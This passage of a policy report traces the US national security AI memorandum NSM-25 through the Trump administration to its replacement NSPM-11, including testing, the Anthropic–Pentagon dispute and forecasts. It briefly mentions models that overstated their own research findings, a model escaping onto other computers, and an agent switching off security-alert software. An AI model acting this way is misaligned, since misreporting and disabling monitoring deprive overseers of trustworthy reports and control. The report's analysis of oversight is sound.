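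The memorandum did cover this kind of behaviour, since it required testers to find out whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". It paid less attention to where that behaviour would happen. The public orders on testing discuss how to protect nuclear secrets and how to avoid the impression that biological tests are weapons work. They don't require testers to keep a model away from other people's computers, or require anyone to tell the US or a foreign government when a model gets out. A longer list of risks would not have fixed this. The Energy Department's secure facilities might have contained such a model, but most testing took place at companies and civilian institutes.

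Another gap in the memorandum was false reports by AI systems about their own work. Epoch's researchers had to check every result because both models had overstated their findings. An agency that delegates analysis to AI faces the same problem. The memorandum's general concern with "inaccurate outputs" covers ordinary mistakes better than misleading claims of success.

### Where events fell on Sullivan's range

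Sullivan had described a range from exponential growth "well within this decade" to a plateau that might already have begun. The plateau did not happen. The ARC-AGI-3 scores and the revenue figures show that AI did not stall in 2024, and a considerable slowdown fits the evidence almost as badly.

People at the slow end of the range had also told Sullivan that the "last-mile work" of applying existing AI would matter most, and this second idea has held up better. They would have expected Hong's finding that the best models could not meet an ordinary employer's standard, even though new capabilities kept arriving.

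At the fast end, capabilities were supposed to grow by "building on themselves", which is a stronger claim than that they would grow fast. If AI assistance makes progress 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's figure, and the effect stays the same, three years bring 5.7 years' worth of progress at the old rate. If each year's better models multiply the speed by another 1.9, three years bring 1.9 + 3.6 + 6.9, or about 12.4 years' worth. The two cases are identical in the first year, so a single measurement can't establish the stronger claim. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, but very little about whether the speed-up was growing.

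On a scale from 0 for the plateau to 10 for the fast end as Sullivan described it, events up to December 2026 rate about 7 or 8. This rating is a judgement. Someone could defend a 9 by focusing on benchmarks, mathematics or hacking, or a 6 by focusing on dependable office work, but anything below 5 would be hard to defend. The decade still had more than three years left. If Epoch AI's test were repeated and a model invented something as good as the human technique, that would justify raising the rating more than another perfect benchmark score would.

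## What happened to the memorandum under the Trump administration?

Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had called for NSM-25 on the day he returned to office, but he left the memorandum in force until 5 June 2026. It had been in force for 88 days under Joe Biden, who signed it, and remained so for 501 under Trump. Trump's officials therefore inherited nearly all its deadlines, with no public statement on whether he wanted them to meet any.

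### The review of January 2025

Trump cancelled Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. MeriTalk reported that the administration did not immediately say what, if anything, would replace it. The cancellation changed little by itself because agencies had already finished nearly all the order's tasks, according to *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, a commentary published that week by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

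The policies that agencies had written under the order were still in force. On 23 January, Trump ordered three White House advisers, including the national security adviser, to "immediately review" all policies, directives, regulations, orders and other actions "taken pursuant to" Biden's order (Executive Order 14179, quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration’s AI Regulatory Approach* (2025), officials then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of enhancing America's "global AI dominance".

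As worded, Trump's order included NSM-25 in the review, because Biden had issued the memorandum to meet a requirement in section 4.8 of his earlier order. The Council on Foreign Relations read Trump's order the same way. It is less clear what the reviewers did with the memorandum. FedScoop's *Trump orders review of Biden admin’s AI work* reports that the White House did not respond when asked for its position on NSM-25.

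The Council on Foreign Relations saw three possible outcomes of the review. Trump might keep the policies that supported American leadership, probably including much of NSM-25, but cut their reporting requirements. He might repeal everything and start again, or repeal everything without replacing it. He did none of these for sixteen months, then chose something close to repealing everything and starting again.

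WilmerHale noted in April 2025 that NSM-25 was still in effect, and called it the most obvious of Biden's AI directives to have survived. A speaker on the Just Security podcast episode *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* also described it as "still in place". But a directive can be in force without anyone following it. Shaw had thought Trump might informally tell agencies to stop following the memorandum, and such an instruction might never have become public.

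The revocations also left the memorandum and the Framework referring to cancelled documents. The memorandum took some of its definitions, such as "dual-use foundation model", from Executive Order 14110. The Framework drew on a list in M-24-10 of AI uses that affect people's rights. M-24-10 contained the White House budget office's rules for AI in the rest of the government, which the office replaced in April 2025. An official following the Framework exactly would have had to decide whether the old list still applied.

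### Biden's last orders on chips and data centres

In his final week in office, Biden added two measures that applied the memorandum's claim that AI development depends heavily on computing power. One was an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which restricted exports of the weights of certain closed models and limited where companies could build large clusters of AI chips abroad. WilmerHale reported complaints that the rule burdened cloud companies and would hurt American chip makers in foreign markets. The Commerce Department had put off enforcement until 15 May 2025, and on 13 May it announced that it would rescind the rule.

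The other measure, Executive Order 14141, required the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three federal sites that companies could lease for AI data centres and new clean power plants. Both missed the 28 February deadline for listing sites publicly. The Energy Department named 16 possible sites on 3 April. According to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, from the legal database Counsel Stack, Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025 through an order of his own. Trump's order also aimed to speed up data centre construction, including on federal land, but dropped the emphasis on clean power.

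The two measures fared differently because the export rule limited what American companies could sell, while the infrastructure order offered them land and faster permits. Trump could cancel the text of the infrastructure order and keep most of its aims, as he later did with several parts of NSM-25.

### Which tasks carried on

Voluntary testing of models continued under a renamed institute. Executive Order 14179 did not mention the AI Safety Institute, and WilmerHale reported that some AI companies wrote to ask the administration to keep the institute testing models. Others wanted it to become a "front door" through which companies could deal with the government on national security. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI remained the industry's main contact for voluntary agreements and continued to test for cyber,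 biological and chemical dangers.

The institute could count OpenAI's o1 towards the two frontier models it was meant to test under NSM-25 by April 2025. Under Trump, the testers also began evaluating foreign models, and in September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The memorandum's public orders had not included tests of foreign models, but such tests help officials judge how large the American lead is.

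Work on nuclear risks also continued. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the National Nuclear Security Administration had built a program to tell worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, which was right 96% of the time in early tests. The program was a safeguard for a commercial product, so it does not show whether the Energy Department set up the fast, automated classified testing that the memorandum described.

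The National Security Agency's classified cyber tests have a clearer successor in Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on early government access to new models, which relies on similar tests. The order suggests that the agency could run such tests by mid-2026, or that officials expected it to be able to soon. It does not show that the agency developed this ability because of NSM-25, since models had become much better at hacking in the meantime.

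The new administration shared the memorandum's aims for purchasing and pursued them through its own instructions. On 6 March 2025, according to WilmerHale, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to move from a "hardware-centric to a software-centric approach". In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, released with NSPM-11. Hegseth had his own reasons for wanting faster purchasing, so the memorandum deserves little credit for these changes.

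The guidance that agencies had to write about their own use of AI is harder to trace. Section 3(e) of NSPM-11 directs agencies to "update all relevant policies and guidance", which implies that they had some by June 2026 but does not show how much of it they had written for NSM-25.

### Why Trump replaced it

The White House text of NSPM-11 blames "previous administrations" for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI, dangerous dependence on single suppliers, and obstacles to giving troops the most advanced technology. The White House fact sheet is blunter about NSM-25, calling it "an outdated document" that burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". The fact sheet does not identify the mandates or explain what was outdated.

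The complaint about bureaucracy has some basis, since the Framework's assessments, inventories and waiver reports all take time. Biden's officials had argued that clear rules would speed up adoption. Nobody has published the evidence that would show whether the Framework slowed adoption or sped it up, such as how long agencies took to approve AI systems before and after it.

The complaint about single suppliers doesn't fit the text of the 2024 memorandum well, since it told agencies to promote competition among AI developers and make it easier to buy from newcomers. Agencies may still have come to depend on one company in practice. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic had made this a pressing issue by June 2026, and the headline of Freedberg (2026), *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, directly links the new memorandum to that dispute.

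In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two contract limits that barred the use of its models in lethal autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's actions in February and March as unprecedented coercion of a prominent American technology firm.

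Two clauses of NSPM-11 address this kind of dispute:

- Section 2(c) tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that a mission depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.
- Section 3(b) tells them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. It also covers subcontractors. An agency can grant a waiver for up to a year, but its head must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

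These clauses also rest on an assumption about AI's capabilities. The rule against switching systems off makes sense only if agencies already rely on AI for important work or soon will, because a supplier who withdraws a model from a pilot project causes only an inconvenience. In October 2024 officials were still talking about pilots and experiments, but twenty months later the government was writing rules for AI it could not do without.

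The approval rule may also delay useful changes. If a company discovers that certain requests can make an installed model leak secrets, it would normally send out a corrected version at once, but under section 2(c) it needs the agency's approval first. That is sensible for a weapon, where an untested change could be worse than the flaw, but less so for a translation tool.

### What NSPM-11 assumed about AI

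NSPM-11 is much shorter than NSM-25 and gives its readers less to check.

| Subject | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of AI | "Has emerged as an era-defining technology" | "Will be among the most transformative technologies to national security" in US history |
| Causes of progress | Algorithms, hardware, investment and data | None given |
| Future capability | "May continue to become more powerful and general-purpose" | No forecast; capabilities are "rapidly evolving" |
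| Frontier model | Defined by performance relative to the best of its time | Mentioned but not defined |
| Dangers to test for in new models | Cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear threats, autonomous misbehaviour, and AI that builds dangerous AI | None listed in the public text |
| Regular updates | Periodic for the Framework, yearly for agencies' guidance | Yearly for the autonomous weapons directive and agencies' guidance |

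The sentence about importance is stronger than anything comparable in NSM-25. "Will be" leaves no room for a plateau that makes AI a disappointment. But the claim is about national security, where the other technologies in that class might include nuclear weapons and satellites, not about the wider economy. It is also weak evidence of a considered forecast, because the document uses superlatives freely. Two paragraphs later, it calls the American military the most effective and moral in history.

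NSPM-11 does not mention AGI or superintelligence either. It has no equivalent of NSM-25's test for models that develop other dangerous models, although AI was doing far more of the AI companies' research in 2026 than in 2024. The classified annex, which NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days to issue, may cover these matters.

Because NSM-25 listed the drivers of AI progress, an official reading it in 2026 could check spending, chips and algorithms to judge whether the reason for expecting progress still held. NSPM-11 calls AI's capabilities "rapidly evolving" without saying why, so a reader who suspected that progress was slowing would have no stated reason to check.

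NSPM-11's lack of a definition of a frontier model matters less than it would have in NSM-25, because NSPM-11 uses the term mainly when it orders agencies to make "the most advanced frontier models" available to their staff without delay, and buyers can usually tell which models are new and good. Testers need a clearer boundary, which Executive Order 14409 supplies with its category of "covered frontier models". Together, the two June 2026 documents kept a category based on a model's capabilities, but only its hacking capabilities.

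NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to review DOD Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive has governed these weapons since 2012 and never had a fixed revision cycle before. The Pentagon last updated it in January 2023. The new requirement assumes that AI can change enough in a year to make rules for weapons obsolete. NSM-25 made much the same assumption about agencies' guidance, but it relied on a committee of deputies to decide when the Framework itself needed attention. A yearly review is harder to forget, but officials might still not consider a sudden advance until many months after it happened.

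### Steering, control and distillation

The most interesting additions in NSPM-11 are in its definitions. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines *steerability* as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives, and *controllability* as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary.

NSM-25's list of nine risks did not include a system that pursues aims its operators did not give it. The new definitions come closer to covering that danger. In the earlier example, the agent that switches off the software raising security alerts shows a failure of steerability, because its operators failed to make it pursue what they wanted. If they notice and turn the software back on, they still have controllability. An official who must check for both properties before buying the agent has at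 least been told to consider the problem. The memorandum also directs agencies to prioritize research on both.

The definitions suit AI that acts, such as an agent working through a long task, because it has objectives. A program that marks vehicles on satellite photographs hardly has any. AI companies were selling agents widely by June 2026, so the drafters probably had them in mind.

The dispute with Anthropic suggests another explanation. A commander would also find a model hard to steer if its maker had trained it to refuse certain orders. The phrase "a given set of objectives" could be meant to protect people from an AI with its own aims, to protect the chain of command from a company's ethics policy, or both. The memorandum sets no standard for how steerable or controllable a system must be.

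NSPM-11 also reflects a change in how rivals might obtain American AI. It gave several agencies 120 days to develop partnerships that help companies protect their technology, including from "malicious distillation attacks". In *distillation*, someone asks a strong model many questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. A rival can do this without stealing the weights, which were the clearest example of what NSM-25 was meant to protect. To stop it, the company has to notice suspicious customers. The help includes threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and staff vetting.

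NSPM-11 gives no orders to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, or to the Department of Health and Human Services, and neither department's secretary is among its 15 addressees. NSM-25 was addressed to both secretaries. NSPM-11 divides the work of dealing with AI developers among the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. CAISI can continue to operate without being mentioned in NSPM-11, but it no longer has the support of a presidential security directive.

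### How experts and lawmakers responded

Vinh Nguyen, who had been the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, mostly approved of Trump's memorandum in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. He thought it showed a government adapting to its dependence on AI companies, because the national security agencies run on AI that they did not design and cannot replicate. Since the agencies could not build better AI than the companies, they would manage them through contracts, hire several at once so that none became a choke point, and develop their own ways to check the products.

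Nguyen contrasted this with Biden's approach of having a civilian standards body run voluntary tests on frontier models and pressing for shared international norms. In his view, NSPM-11 brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract. This gives the government more leverage over suppliers, who can lose a sale if they fail, but none over models it doesn't buy, however dangerous they are. NSM-25's voluntary tests were aimed at models in general, including ones no agency would use.

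He also thought the dispute with Anthropic had exposed an open question in NSPM-11. The memorandum forbids unlawful domestic surveillance but does not settle whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is unlawful. Nguyen wanted Congress to write the prohibition and the memorandum's other main elements into law, and to fund independent evaluation.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said NSPM-11 paid "lip service" to constitutional rights and gave agencies little idea of how to protect them. It criticised the new memorandum for not replacing the Framework. It also objected to references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also cover non-citizens in the United States.

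EPIC was right about the text as it stood on 5 June. Section 3(f) of NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", and the Framework fits that description better than any other document, though the section does not name it. But section 3(c) gave officials 90 days to issue a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, which had to match the rules for the rest of the government as far as appropriate. How serious the loss is therefore depends on what that policy contains and what agencies did in the meantime. On the second objection, NSPM-11 also requires AI use to comply with the Constitution generally, so the references to citizens do not remove anyone's rights, though they could still influence which complaints an agency takes seriously.

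In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Giovanni Rocco of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more positive, welcoming the updated military policies and the plans to recruit technical talent. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed.

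Senator Ruben Gallego focused on the weapons directive in a letter to Hegseth, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He wrote that the existing rules require autonomous weapons to work as intended, operate only within set areas, allow people to stop them and resist an enemy's manipulation. He warned that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. NSPM-11 calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. It does not tell the Pentagon to loosen the directive, and either a stricter or a looser version could satisfy it.

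### What was due in September and October 2026

Four tasks were due by 3 September, 90 days after the signing: the updated weapons directive, the new governance policy, the classified annex and a plan for giving agencies enough computing power. (Small Wars Journal (2026) also lists the ending of contracts among the 90-day tasks, but the memorandum sets no deadline for that.) Another seven were due by 3 October:

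- faster purchasing procedures for models from several suppliers
- partnerships with AI companies on security
- shared exchanges of data and models between agencies
- a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government could call on
- a training curriculum for national security staff
- a joint strategy for managing AI risks
- standard methods for testing AI systems

The weapons directive is the easiest to follow, because the Pentagon published the earlier versions. The revision was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions rather than a complete rewrite. According to the article, people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably, which can lead to dangerous mistakes in deciding how to deploy a weapon. No report of a revised directive had appeared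 by early December, three months after the deadline.

Meanwhile, on 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations. Her account covers acquisition powers, careers in robotics and talks with Congress, but does not mention Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon may have finished revising the directive without announcing it. If not, it was setting up the command while the revised rules for autonomous weapons were overdue.

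Outsiders have less information about the other tasks. The annex is classified. NSPM-11 requires officials to "develop" the computing plan, but not to publish it. The risk strategy and the testing methods had to go to White House advisers for review before publication, so an agency could meet the October deadline without publishing anything. The Framework required agencies to publish yearly totals of their waivers, so the public will get less information than before unless the new governance policy restores something similar.

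### How the January 2025 predictions turned out

Just before Trump took office, Shaw predicted, topic by topic, which parts of NSM-25 would survive. None of the original text remained in force after 5 June 2026, so a more informative test of the predictions is whether the administration continued the same work by other means.

| Topic | Shaw's prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
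| Bias and discrimination | Trump would probably repeal these parts, and do so first | They went, but in the same sentence as everything else | Right, except on timing |
| Testing and risk management | Many provisions might survive because they put no duties on companies | Voluntary testing continued under CAISI; the Framework went | Half right |
| Foreign threats | Trump would continue or expand these efforts, and probably name China | More help for companies against theft; looser chip exports; NSPM-11 does not name China | Half right |
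| Infrastructure | Trump would continue or expand it, without the focus on clean power | New orders on permits and computing facilities | Right |
| Talent | Recruitment and training would probably survive; immigration was uncertain | A talent reserve and curriculum, but nothing on visas | Right on recruitment |

Shaw's predictions score four out of five, counting half marks. This slightly overstates his accuracy, because he hedged most of them and repeatedly said the whole document might be repealed.

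He thought the safety provisions might last because they were voluntary for companies. Voluntary testing did last, at CAISI. The Framework also put no duties on companies, but it did not last because it put duties on agencies, which the new administration thought were moving too slowly.

Shaw listed continued efforts to slow China's development of advanced AI among the responses that "seem locked in". The withdrawal of the export rule in May 2025 was consistent with that, since the rule mostly affected other countries. But in December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Those chips were far more powerful than the ones Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell there. Shaw had mentioned that Trump might trade export restrictions for concessions, but not that this could undo his main prediction.

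He was right not to predict what Trump would do about immigration. NSM-25 had directed officials to bring AI specialists into the country quickly. Trump spoke warmly of skilled-worker visas shortly before his inauguration, but in September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main route for such workers. NSPM-11 calls for agencies to hire AI talent faster but does not mention recruiting it from abroad.
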